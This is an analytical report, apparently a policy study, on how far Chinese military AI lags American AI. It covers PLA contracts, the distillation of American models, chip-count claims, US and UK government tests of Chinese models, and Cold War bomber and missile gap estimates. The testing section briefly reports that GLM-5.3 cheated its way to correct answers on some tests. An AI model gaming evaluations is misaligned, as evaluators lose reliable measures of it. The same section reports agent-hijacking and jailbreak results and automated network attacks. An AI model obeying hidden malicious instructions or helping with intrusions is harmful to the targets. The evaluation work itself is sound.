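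Contract awards are better evidence, since they name a winner. Two studies by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, use large sets of PLA contract records. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but that younger private firms and civilian universities were also winning contracts. This supports the American view that military-civil fusion is happening in practice. Public notices omit secret purchases, so the figures are probably too low, perhaps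 especially for the systems that would worry American planners most.

The committees' other military finding, reported in an annex, was that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is understood to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but they did not say what was discussed. A channel could mean joint work on cyber weapons, but officers would also visit for a sales meeting, a security inspection or a recruitment drive. Readers can't tell how much of the committees' confidence in a channel comes from the visits and how much from material in the classified annex.

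### Eighty papers on distillation

Baptista's July 2026 report described how Chinese military researchers used American models to train their own systems through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for the report. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had already analysed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters checked those and found about two dozen more cases.

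Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified work. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that monitors social media.

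This is strong evidence that the researchers did these things, because they described them in print. It is weaker evidence of how common the practice is. Reuters called it widespread, but the article does not say how many papers military researchers published in total, so 80 could be a large or a tiny share. Distillation is also a standard way of shrinking any model. Two of the most military examples involved distillation, but Reuters named no American model as the source for either. One was a drone that analyses live video when it loses contact with its operator, and the other was a target-recognition system that researchers tested in simulated naval operations.

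The American models in the clearest cases were also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024. Meta had made a similar objection when Reuters reported that PLA-linked researchers had adapted its Llama model. In Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a company spokesperson called the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant beside China's own investment. Meta had an obvious motive, since it wanted to keep releasing models. An old model can still be good enough for a simple job such as summarising code. Papers also come out well after the work they describe, so the same researchers may since have moved to newer models.

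### Tracing two numbers about chips

The Pentagon's report says that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series processors. It also says that Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million Ascend 910B logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei combines two of them in its more advanced 910C chip. Officials named no source for either figure, and both had appeared in public months before the report.

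The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gave the fullest early account of the DeepSeek figure in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published on 31 January 2025. The firm wrote, "We believe they have access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs". GPUs are the processors that most AI developers use. The number was already circulating, and SemiAnalysis was correcting people who had reported it as 50,000 H100s, the most powerful version. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, one of them was Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who had made the claim on CNBC. SemiAnalysis divided the total into about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, which Nvidia had modified for China, and 30,000 of the weaker H20s.

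*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Gregory Allen's March 2025 paper for the think tank CSIS, repeated the estimate and noted that SemiAnalysis had cited "anonymous industry sources". The Pentagon's December report gave the number but omitted both the words "we believe" and the anonymous sources. It kept the qualification that the chips were "of various types", but said the companies had "stockpiled" them to soften the effect of export controls. That word fits poorly with the account by Patel and colleagues, in which High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips and used them every day for trading, research, and training and running models.

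The Huawei figure has a similar history. In the same CSIS paper, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, Allen wrote that "government officials told CSIS that TSMC manufactured more than 2 million" of the dies, then added "If true". Within days, some reports dropped the hedge. Gülen's *Did Huawei just outsmart US sanctions?* (2025) and TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC via Shell Companies* (2025) both reported that Huawei had obtained "approximately two million". The Pentagon uses the same phrase. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave a much higher estimate.

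| Date | Who published it | Number of dies | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | CSIS, quoted by Tom's Hardware | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials, "if true" |
| March 2025 | Gülen; TechPowerUp | Approximately 2 million | CSIS |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | More than 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis's own research |
| December 2025 | Department of War | Approximately 2 million | None |

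The matching numbers alone would not show that the Pentagon had copied anything, but other details match too. On the same page, officials wrote that Huawei had stockpiled about a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. TrendForce (2025) reported the same finding from the CSIS paper. The officials also cited a prediction by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, that Chinese companies would achieve 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, which Allen had put near the start of his paper. Four details from the CSIS paper therefore appear in one Pentagon paragraph, which does not use the newer estimate of 2.9 million. Someone drafting the paragraph in spring 2025 probably had the CSIS paper, or a summary of it, to hand.

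The Pentagon may still have had its own evidence. TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department after a customer ordered a chip resembling the 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly uncovers Huawei's plot to circumvent US export controls*. American officials could therefore have learned from TSMC how many dies it had shipped. The warning makes the diversion credible, whatever the right count is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, was more cautious than the Pentagon, writing in its later work on Huawei's chips that many of the 910C's dies "reportedly" came from TSMC.

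The number may have started inside a government. Allen did not say which government his officials worked for. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* called them Taiwanese, but the passage that Tom's Hardware quoted does not. If they were American, the figure went from officials to a think tank, then to the press, and then back to officials, who published it as a finding. Allen, who once worked at the Pentagon's AI centre, also took his conclusions to Congress, and in the testimony published as CSIS's *DeepSeek* he again drew on "government sources". A legislator could have heard the same claim from a newspaper, a witness and the Pentagon and mistaken them for three independent sources.

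Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a count is right, and each independent report triples those odds. One report raises the probability to 75 percent, and three raise it to 96 percent, since the odds become 27 to 1. If two of the three merely copied the first, the probability should have stayed at 75 percent. On the public evidence, the Pentagon's two chip figures deserve only about as much confidence as SemiAnalysis and CSIS had already earned for them.

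### The September 2026 advisory

The argument over distillation became an official accusation on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The House committees drew on it two months later. Their chairmen wrote that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

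The official language became firmer over time. In its 2025 report on DeepSeek, the select committee thought it "highly likely" that the company had used unlawful distillation. When the two committees opened their joint inquiry in April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cited "growing concern" about the practice. By November, it had become an official finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

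American companies had supplied detailed evidence in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the select committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies are well placed to know this because they can see the accounts and the questions, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. They cannot see how the answers were used, so the number of exchanges indicates how much the Chinese developers took but little about how much it improved their models. To measure the improvement, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied outputs and compare the results.

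The main disagreement is over how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models narrow the gap with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regarded distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, and China's government has accused Washington of AI "hegemonism". Moonshot denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that the method transfers "selected capabilities" and leaves the smaller model less capable than the one it learned from.

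Well before the advisory, Allen wrote that DeepSeek's technical innovations were real, that researchers outside China had reproduced some of them, and that policymakers would be making a great mistake if they attributed its success to theft and propaganda. American companies already knew some of its methods, but Fortune (2025) quoted him as calling others "genuinely new". SemiAnalysis thought part of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, but also credited DeepSeek with real advances in efficiency. Both were writing about models from early 2025, so their assessments don't establish how much later Chinese models owe to distillation.

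How much Chinese developers depend on copying American models affects what an estimate of the gap means. If they depend mainly on copying, they can follow American companies closely but will struggle to pass them, and better account security would slow them down. If copying helps only a little, the gap reflects China's own research and would stay narrow even if American companies blocked every fraudulent account. The public evidence supports the claim of large-scale copying but does not yet show how much Chinese developers depend on it.

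### What the House committees wanted done

In the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release that accompanied their findings, the chairmen said their investigators had also found that American businesses were having to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. According to the investigators, companies adopted Chinese models because of their cost, the freedom to customise them and performance close to the best available, and the United States had no open-weight competitor at the same price and quality.

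The first group of recommendations is therefore titled "Build the American Alternative". The others cover identifying which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and agreeing rules with allies. According to IANS's summary of the main proposals, the chairmen want the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and the riskiest functions of critical infrastructure. They also want a standard that would let buyers find out which model underlies a product that a supplier sells under another name.

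The evidence supports some of these proposals better than others. A labelling standard would be useful whether or not the PLA is connected to Zhipu, because buyers need to know what a product contains to assess its risks. The chairmen's warning that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss is harder to judge. They pointed to breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model inside it. That case shows that criminals can misuse an open-weight model, but not that a company such as Airbnb runs a risk by using one to answer customers' questions.

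### Evidence of weakness

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) looked for what the PLA does badly. In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study published that November, they say that analyses of the PLA "overwhelmingly focus on improvements and strengths" and that they want to restore some balance. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land. These people can describe how Chinese crews behave, which contract notices and satellite photographs don't show. Most of them did not want to be named, so readers have to trust the authors' selection.

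The authors agree that China has improved in almost every area and is devoting significant resources to AI, but they argue that equipment does not turn directly into fighting ability. They found likely weaknesses in anti-submarine warfare, logistics far from China, and operations that combine several services. A PLA unit also has both a military commander and a political commissar, which the authors think could slow decisions in combat or cause confusion. Purges have removed many senior officers, and the authors could not tell whether the replacements were chosen for competence or loyalty.

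Several of these problems bear on AI. The study predicts that the PLA will have serious difficulty with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for. Militaries hope AI will help with this, so the weakness gives the PLA a reason to want AI. It also suggests that AI had not yet solved the problem. Faster software would help the PLA little if a commander and a commissar then had to agree on what to do. Corruption could also do harm. The study lists falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluation reports, and if the PLA trained AI on its own records, the training data would include some of these.

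*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024), by Bresnick, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. In these articles, Chinese experts worry about collecting and managing military data, about sensors and communications networks, and about how to test AI systems and trust them. The experts wrote largely for one another, so they had little reason to reassure Americans, but they may have had reason to overstate the problems to get money for solving them. American officials writing about China may have the same motive. The articles also predate the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 and the procurement records in the House report, so the PLA may since have reduced some of these obstacles.

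These studies agree more with the Pentagon report's pages on Zhuhai than with its executive summary. They suggest that the PLA is buying and testing AI widely, but there is little public evidence that it can fight better as a result. However, an accurate account of a rival's weaknesses does not necessarily lead to restraint. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States exploit the weaknesses they found. Because the Chinese navy is poor at hunting submarines, they want Washington and its allies to speed up production of cheap underwater drones that can gather intelligence, lay mines and carry out strikes.

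## Government tests of Chinese AI models

Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. Engineers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, downloaded it from the public website Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers. This let them measure its abilities directly, rather than infer them from purchase notices or journal articles. The US government could photograph Soviet missiles by satellite, but it could not obtain one to test.

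Chinese companies decide how long this access lasts. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights, the trained parameters, for two weeks while it tested safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). American and British testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights, and could run only some of their cyber tests because of the hosting arrangements. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights altogether, CAISI would have to test their models through the companies' online services, if the companies allowed it.

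### What CAISI found

The first evaluation came out in September 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered such tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

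CAISI published two broad evaluations in 2026. The first, published in May, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the second, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covered Zhipu's model and was published in July. The scores below are percentages, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included for comparison.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 39 |
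| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | Not used |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad science questions | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate science questions | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| Three mathematics tests (average) | Solve advanced school problems | 98 | 96 | 97 |

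The Chinese models came close on science and mathematics but fell far behind on hacking and PortBench. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers.

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, whereas it had put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind. This apparent two months of Chinese progress may come partly from a change of tests. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and added a new hacking test. On seven of the eight tests that both Chinese models took, they scored within about two points of each other.

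The later evaluations covered only cyber attacks. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. In a second test, models had to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models became able to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

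CAISI then assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In early December it was still the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the same model and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

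### Cost and security

CAISI's cost comparisons have shifted in China's favour. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. In 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

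*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a far larger saving. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. The choice of American model accounts for much of the difference between the British and CAISI results. CAISI had excluded American models that were much weaker than DeepSeek or cost much more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a buyer choosing the cheapest adequate model, while the British one is more useful to a buyer already paying for a top American model.

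DeepSeek's models were much less secure than the American models in the 2025 tests. Its R1-0528 model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was given, a fault called agent hijacking. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

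GLM-5.2 did better. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, so these figures describe how much effort misuse takes, not whether it is possible.

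### How a score becomes a number of months

CAISI's method comes from school examinations. Under item response theory, an examiner estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

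DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times DeepSeek's. If GPT-5.5 has a 90 percent chance of solving a task, which is odds of 9 to 1, DeepSeek's odds are 9/14 to 1, or a chance of about 39 percent.

CAISI measures the gap in months by checking when American models were last at DeepSeek's level. It found DeepSeek V4 similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the two lines are again roughly eight months apart.

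The length of the lag in months depends on how fast American models were improving at the time. If GPT-5 scored exactly 800 in August 2025, American models gained about 33 points a month until February 2026, when Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 999. If DeepSeek V4 had scored 900, it would have matched the American level of about November 2025, a lag of five months. CAISI's margin of error on DeepSeek's score, 28 points either way, equals a little under a month of progress at that rate.

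American progress then sped up, with GPT-5.5 gaining another 261 points in about two months. At the earlier pace, an eight-month lag would have meant a gap of about 265 points, but DeepSeek trailed by 460. The gap in ability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same.

### Three percent or nine months

In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article, stated in its headline that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months".

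The 3 percent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company. Its analysts put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May, then lowered it to 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. They may be using LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, since The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* mentioned it when reporting their June figure. The source of the nine-month figure is less clear because the headline doesn't cite a study, and "may fall behind" sounds like a forecast of what export controls and a crackdown on distillation could do. The figure is close to CAISI's eight months, but that alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

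A model can be months behind and still score almost as well on some tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, although its average on CAISI's three mathematics tests was only 2 percent below GPT-5.5's. Its average was 55 percent below on the hacking challenges and 17 percent below across all nine tests, weighted equally. Percentage gaps shrink as tests get easier for all models, because a test can no longer show which of two models is better when both score close to 100.

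The estimates also differ in date and in what they compare. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and found an average lag of four months from January 2026, equal to 8 points on its index. It also compared China with the United States over a longer period and found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's separate index for hacking.

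| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Top Chinese and American models | About 3 percent |
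| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and competitors | Up to 9 months, possibly a forecast |

Opinions about the gap vary more than measurements of it. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that it was two to three months. Stanford University's AI Index had found in April that the gap had "largely closed", in the words of Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The best-supported estimate of the lag in hacking, which governments have tested most, is four to seven months. The general lag is less certain because it depends more on the choice of tests.

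### What the tests miss

CAISI's tests do not cover models that laboratories in either country have not released, or public models that the PLA has retrained on its own data.

Scores also depend on the test settings. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommends. On the Chrome test it scored 21 percent in one CAISI document and 24 percent in another two weeks later, presumably because the setup had changed. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers don't get. The British testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thought they had probably underestimated them slightly. Cheating can also make scores too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the security company Irregular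 had found the model doing this on some questions.

The hacking tests come closest to measuring something an armed force could use, because a cyber unit could run the model with little modification. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders, the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but a military network should be harder to attack.

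The tests are less relevant to other weapons, because none of them involves a drone, a radar or a command post. To use GLM-5.2 for targeting, a PLA unit would need suitable sensor data, computers that work in the field, and officers who know when to distrust the output.

### A tester inside the Commerce Department

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and administers the controls on selling chips to China. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's new name, lists its official duties, including assessing adversaries' systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. When the 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,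 Warn Researchers*). Results that make Chinese models look weak help the department promote American AI, though results that make them look strong may help it justify any tightening of chip controls.

The best reply to suspicions of bias is that other people can repeat much of the work. The models' weights are public, and CAISI publishes its formula, most of its tests and the computing budget it allowed. It checked its own setup by reproducing scores that DeepSeek and Zhipu had reported. UK AISI, which does not answer to the Commerce Department, also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The two institutes work together and CAISI uses British testing software, so their results are not fully independent, but the agreement would be hard to explain if CAISI had skewed its result. The findings on DeepSeek's prices and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking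 also would not help sell American models.

PortBench, which produced one of the largest gaps, is a private test that outsiders cannot repeat. Readers therefore have to take some of the evidence for the eight-month lag on trust.

Repeating a published test also cannot reveal what officials chose not to publish. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments. He also wrote that the White House had removed one head of CAISI after four days, that the next had resigned after three months, and that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and relied on journalists for much of this. But the change in content is visible in CAISI's own reports. In 2025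 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on the subject.

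## The bomber gap and the missile gap: how the estimates went wrong

During the 1950s, American intelligence agencies twice overestimated the Soviet Union's long-range forces, first its bombers and then its missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection edited by two former agency analysts, contains the main studies of both errors and about 200 declassified documents.

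Most of the forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA, the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services set out an agreed view and any dissents. The estimates were secret, so the public heard about them through leaks, congressional testimony and campaign speeches, usually as a number without the reservations that went with it.

### Counting bombers over Moscow

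In 1954 the Soviet Union first showed the Bison, a jet bomber that might be able to reach the United States. At the Aviation Day display in Moscow on 13 July 1955, American air attachés (embassy officers who report on foreign air forces) counted ten Bisons, then nine, then nine more. According to Fred Kaplan's history of the missile gap, reprinted in Bird and Bird, Air Force analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union must have built about twice the 28 counted, or 56. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history, gives lower figures, with at least 20 aircraft seen and as many as 40 inferred to exist.

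Soviet crews probably flew the same ten bombers past the stand more than once, as the CIA's historians believe, although Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed it. If they did, an estimate of 56 bombers was already more than five times too high before anyone forecast production.

To forecast production, Air Force analysts studied the Fili plant in Moscow, which built every Bison. They took its floor space from German Second World War aerial photographs and added the extensions that attachés could see from outside. They then assumed that the managers used the space as efficiently as possible, that the plant ran two shifts, and that output would rise along a "learning curve", a rule American aircraft companies used to predict how quickly production improves. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would open a second plant once Fili reached its peak. From this they estimated that the Soviet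 Union could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. Apart from the floor space, the inputs were assumptions based on how an efficient American company might have run the plant.

The total also matched what analysts expected. American targeting studies had concluded that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to attack the United States, and analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted that ability. In the estimate of March 1956, which the CIA history reproduces, analysts admitted that the evidence was "sometimes even fragmentary" and that they were relying partly on what Soviet leaders might think they needed. They thought the Soviet Union was likely to acquire the forces they described, but could not say so with confidence. They named a switch to missiles as one thing that might prove them wrong, and Soviet leaders did make that switch.

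Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, puts the forecasts of 1955 to 1957 at 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150 in service, plus about 50 that it used as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight.

CIA economists studied the tail numbers on Bisons in the attachés' photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The economists concluded that Fili built the aircraft in batches of five, rather than ten as the Air Force had assumed, which cut the estimated output by about half.

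Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small, but it did not have to be large. If half of all Bisons had numbers ending in 5 to 9, and the attachés had photographed just ten different aircraft at random, the chance of seeing none of those numbers would have been about one in a thousand.

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, provided a more direct check. It first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* records that by 10 July pilots had photographed nine Soviet bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House could then turn down Air Force requests for extra B-52 bombers, according to the C&E Museum.

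But empty bases did not prove that Fili was idle. The U-2 was also so secret that the CIA could not reveal the source of the new production figures it began supplying in November 1956. The dispute went on, and the forecasts were not roughly accurate until 1958.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

By then Americans were more worried about missiles. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. From 1954 to March 1957, Garthoff writes, American analysts expected the first working Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. After Sputnik they changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and predicted hundreds of missiles soon afterwards.

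Kaplan argues that the Air Force's forecast of 500 ICBMs was its old forecast of 500 bombers with the weapon changed. The matching figures do not prove this, and the successful test had given analysts a new reason for alarm. But they had no solid evidence of missile production from which to derive 500, and they still believed that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to attack the United States.

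Accounts differ on who predicted what in late 1957. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the CIA expected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500. Garthoff writes that both numbers came from a single agreed estimate, which gave 100 for mid-1959 and up to 500 for mid-1961. Counts of the actual Soviet force also differ. The Arms Control Association reports two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, while the CIA later counted four launchers for both mid-1960 and mid-1961.

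The table combines these figures with those from three other sources: a study by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird; the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the September 1961 estimate, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A dash marks a forecast that these sources do not give separately.

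| Forecast made | For | CIA or agreed figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | — | 2 |
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | — | — | 4 |
| Early 1960 | End of 1960 | 36 | Higher | — | 2 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of range | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | — | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
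| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1961 (Air Force) or September (others) | 10–25 | About 50 | — | 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 | — | 91 |

The agencies were wrong about the present as well as the future. In June 1961, their agreed estimate of the Soviet missile force at that time was at least twelve times the actual number. Only the Army and Navy, which estimated "a few", were right.

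### Arguing over missing evidence

Much of the dispute was about how to interpret the agencies' failure to find more missiles. By the summer of 1958 they had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number was much higher. A committee under an Air Force colonel investigated and found nothing to support this. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

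Lanphier had noticed a real inconsistency, though. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so six tests did not fit with a forecast of 100 working ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. The forecast was wrong, but Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing tests.

The Soviet Union also took a long break from missile testing in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force believed the missile had no problems and the Soviet Union was already deploying it quickly. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected unsolved technical problems, and they were right. A panel of engineers and officers advising Dulles had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme.

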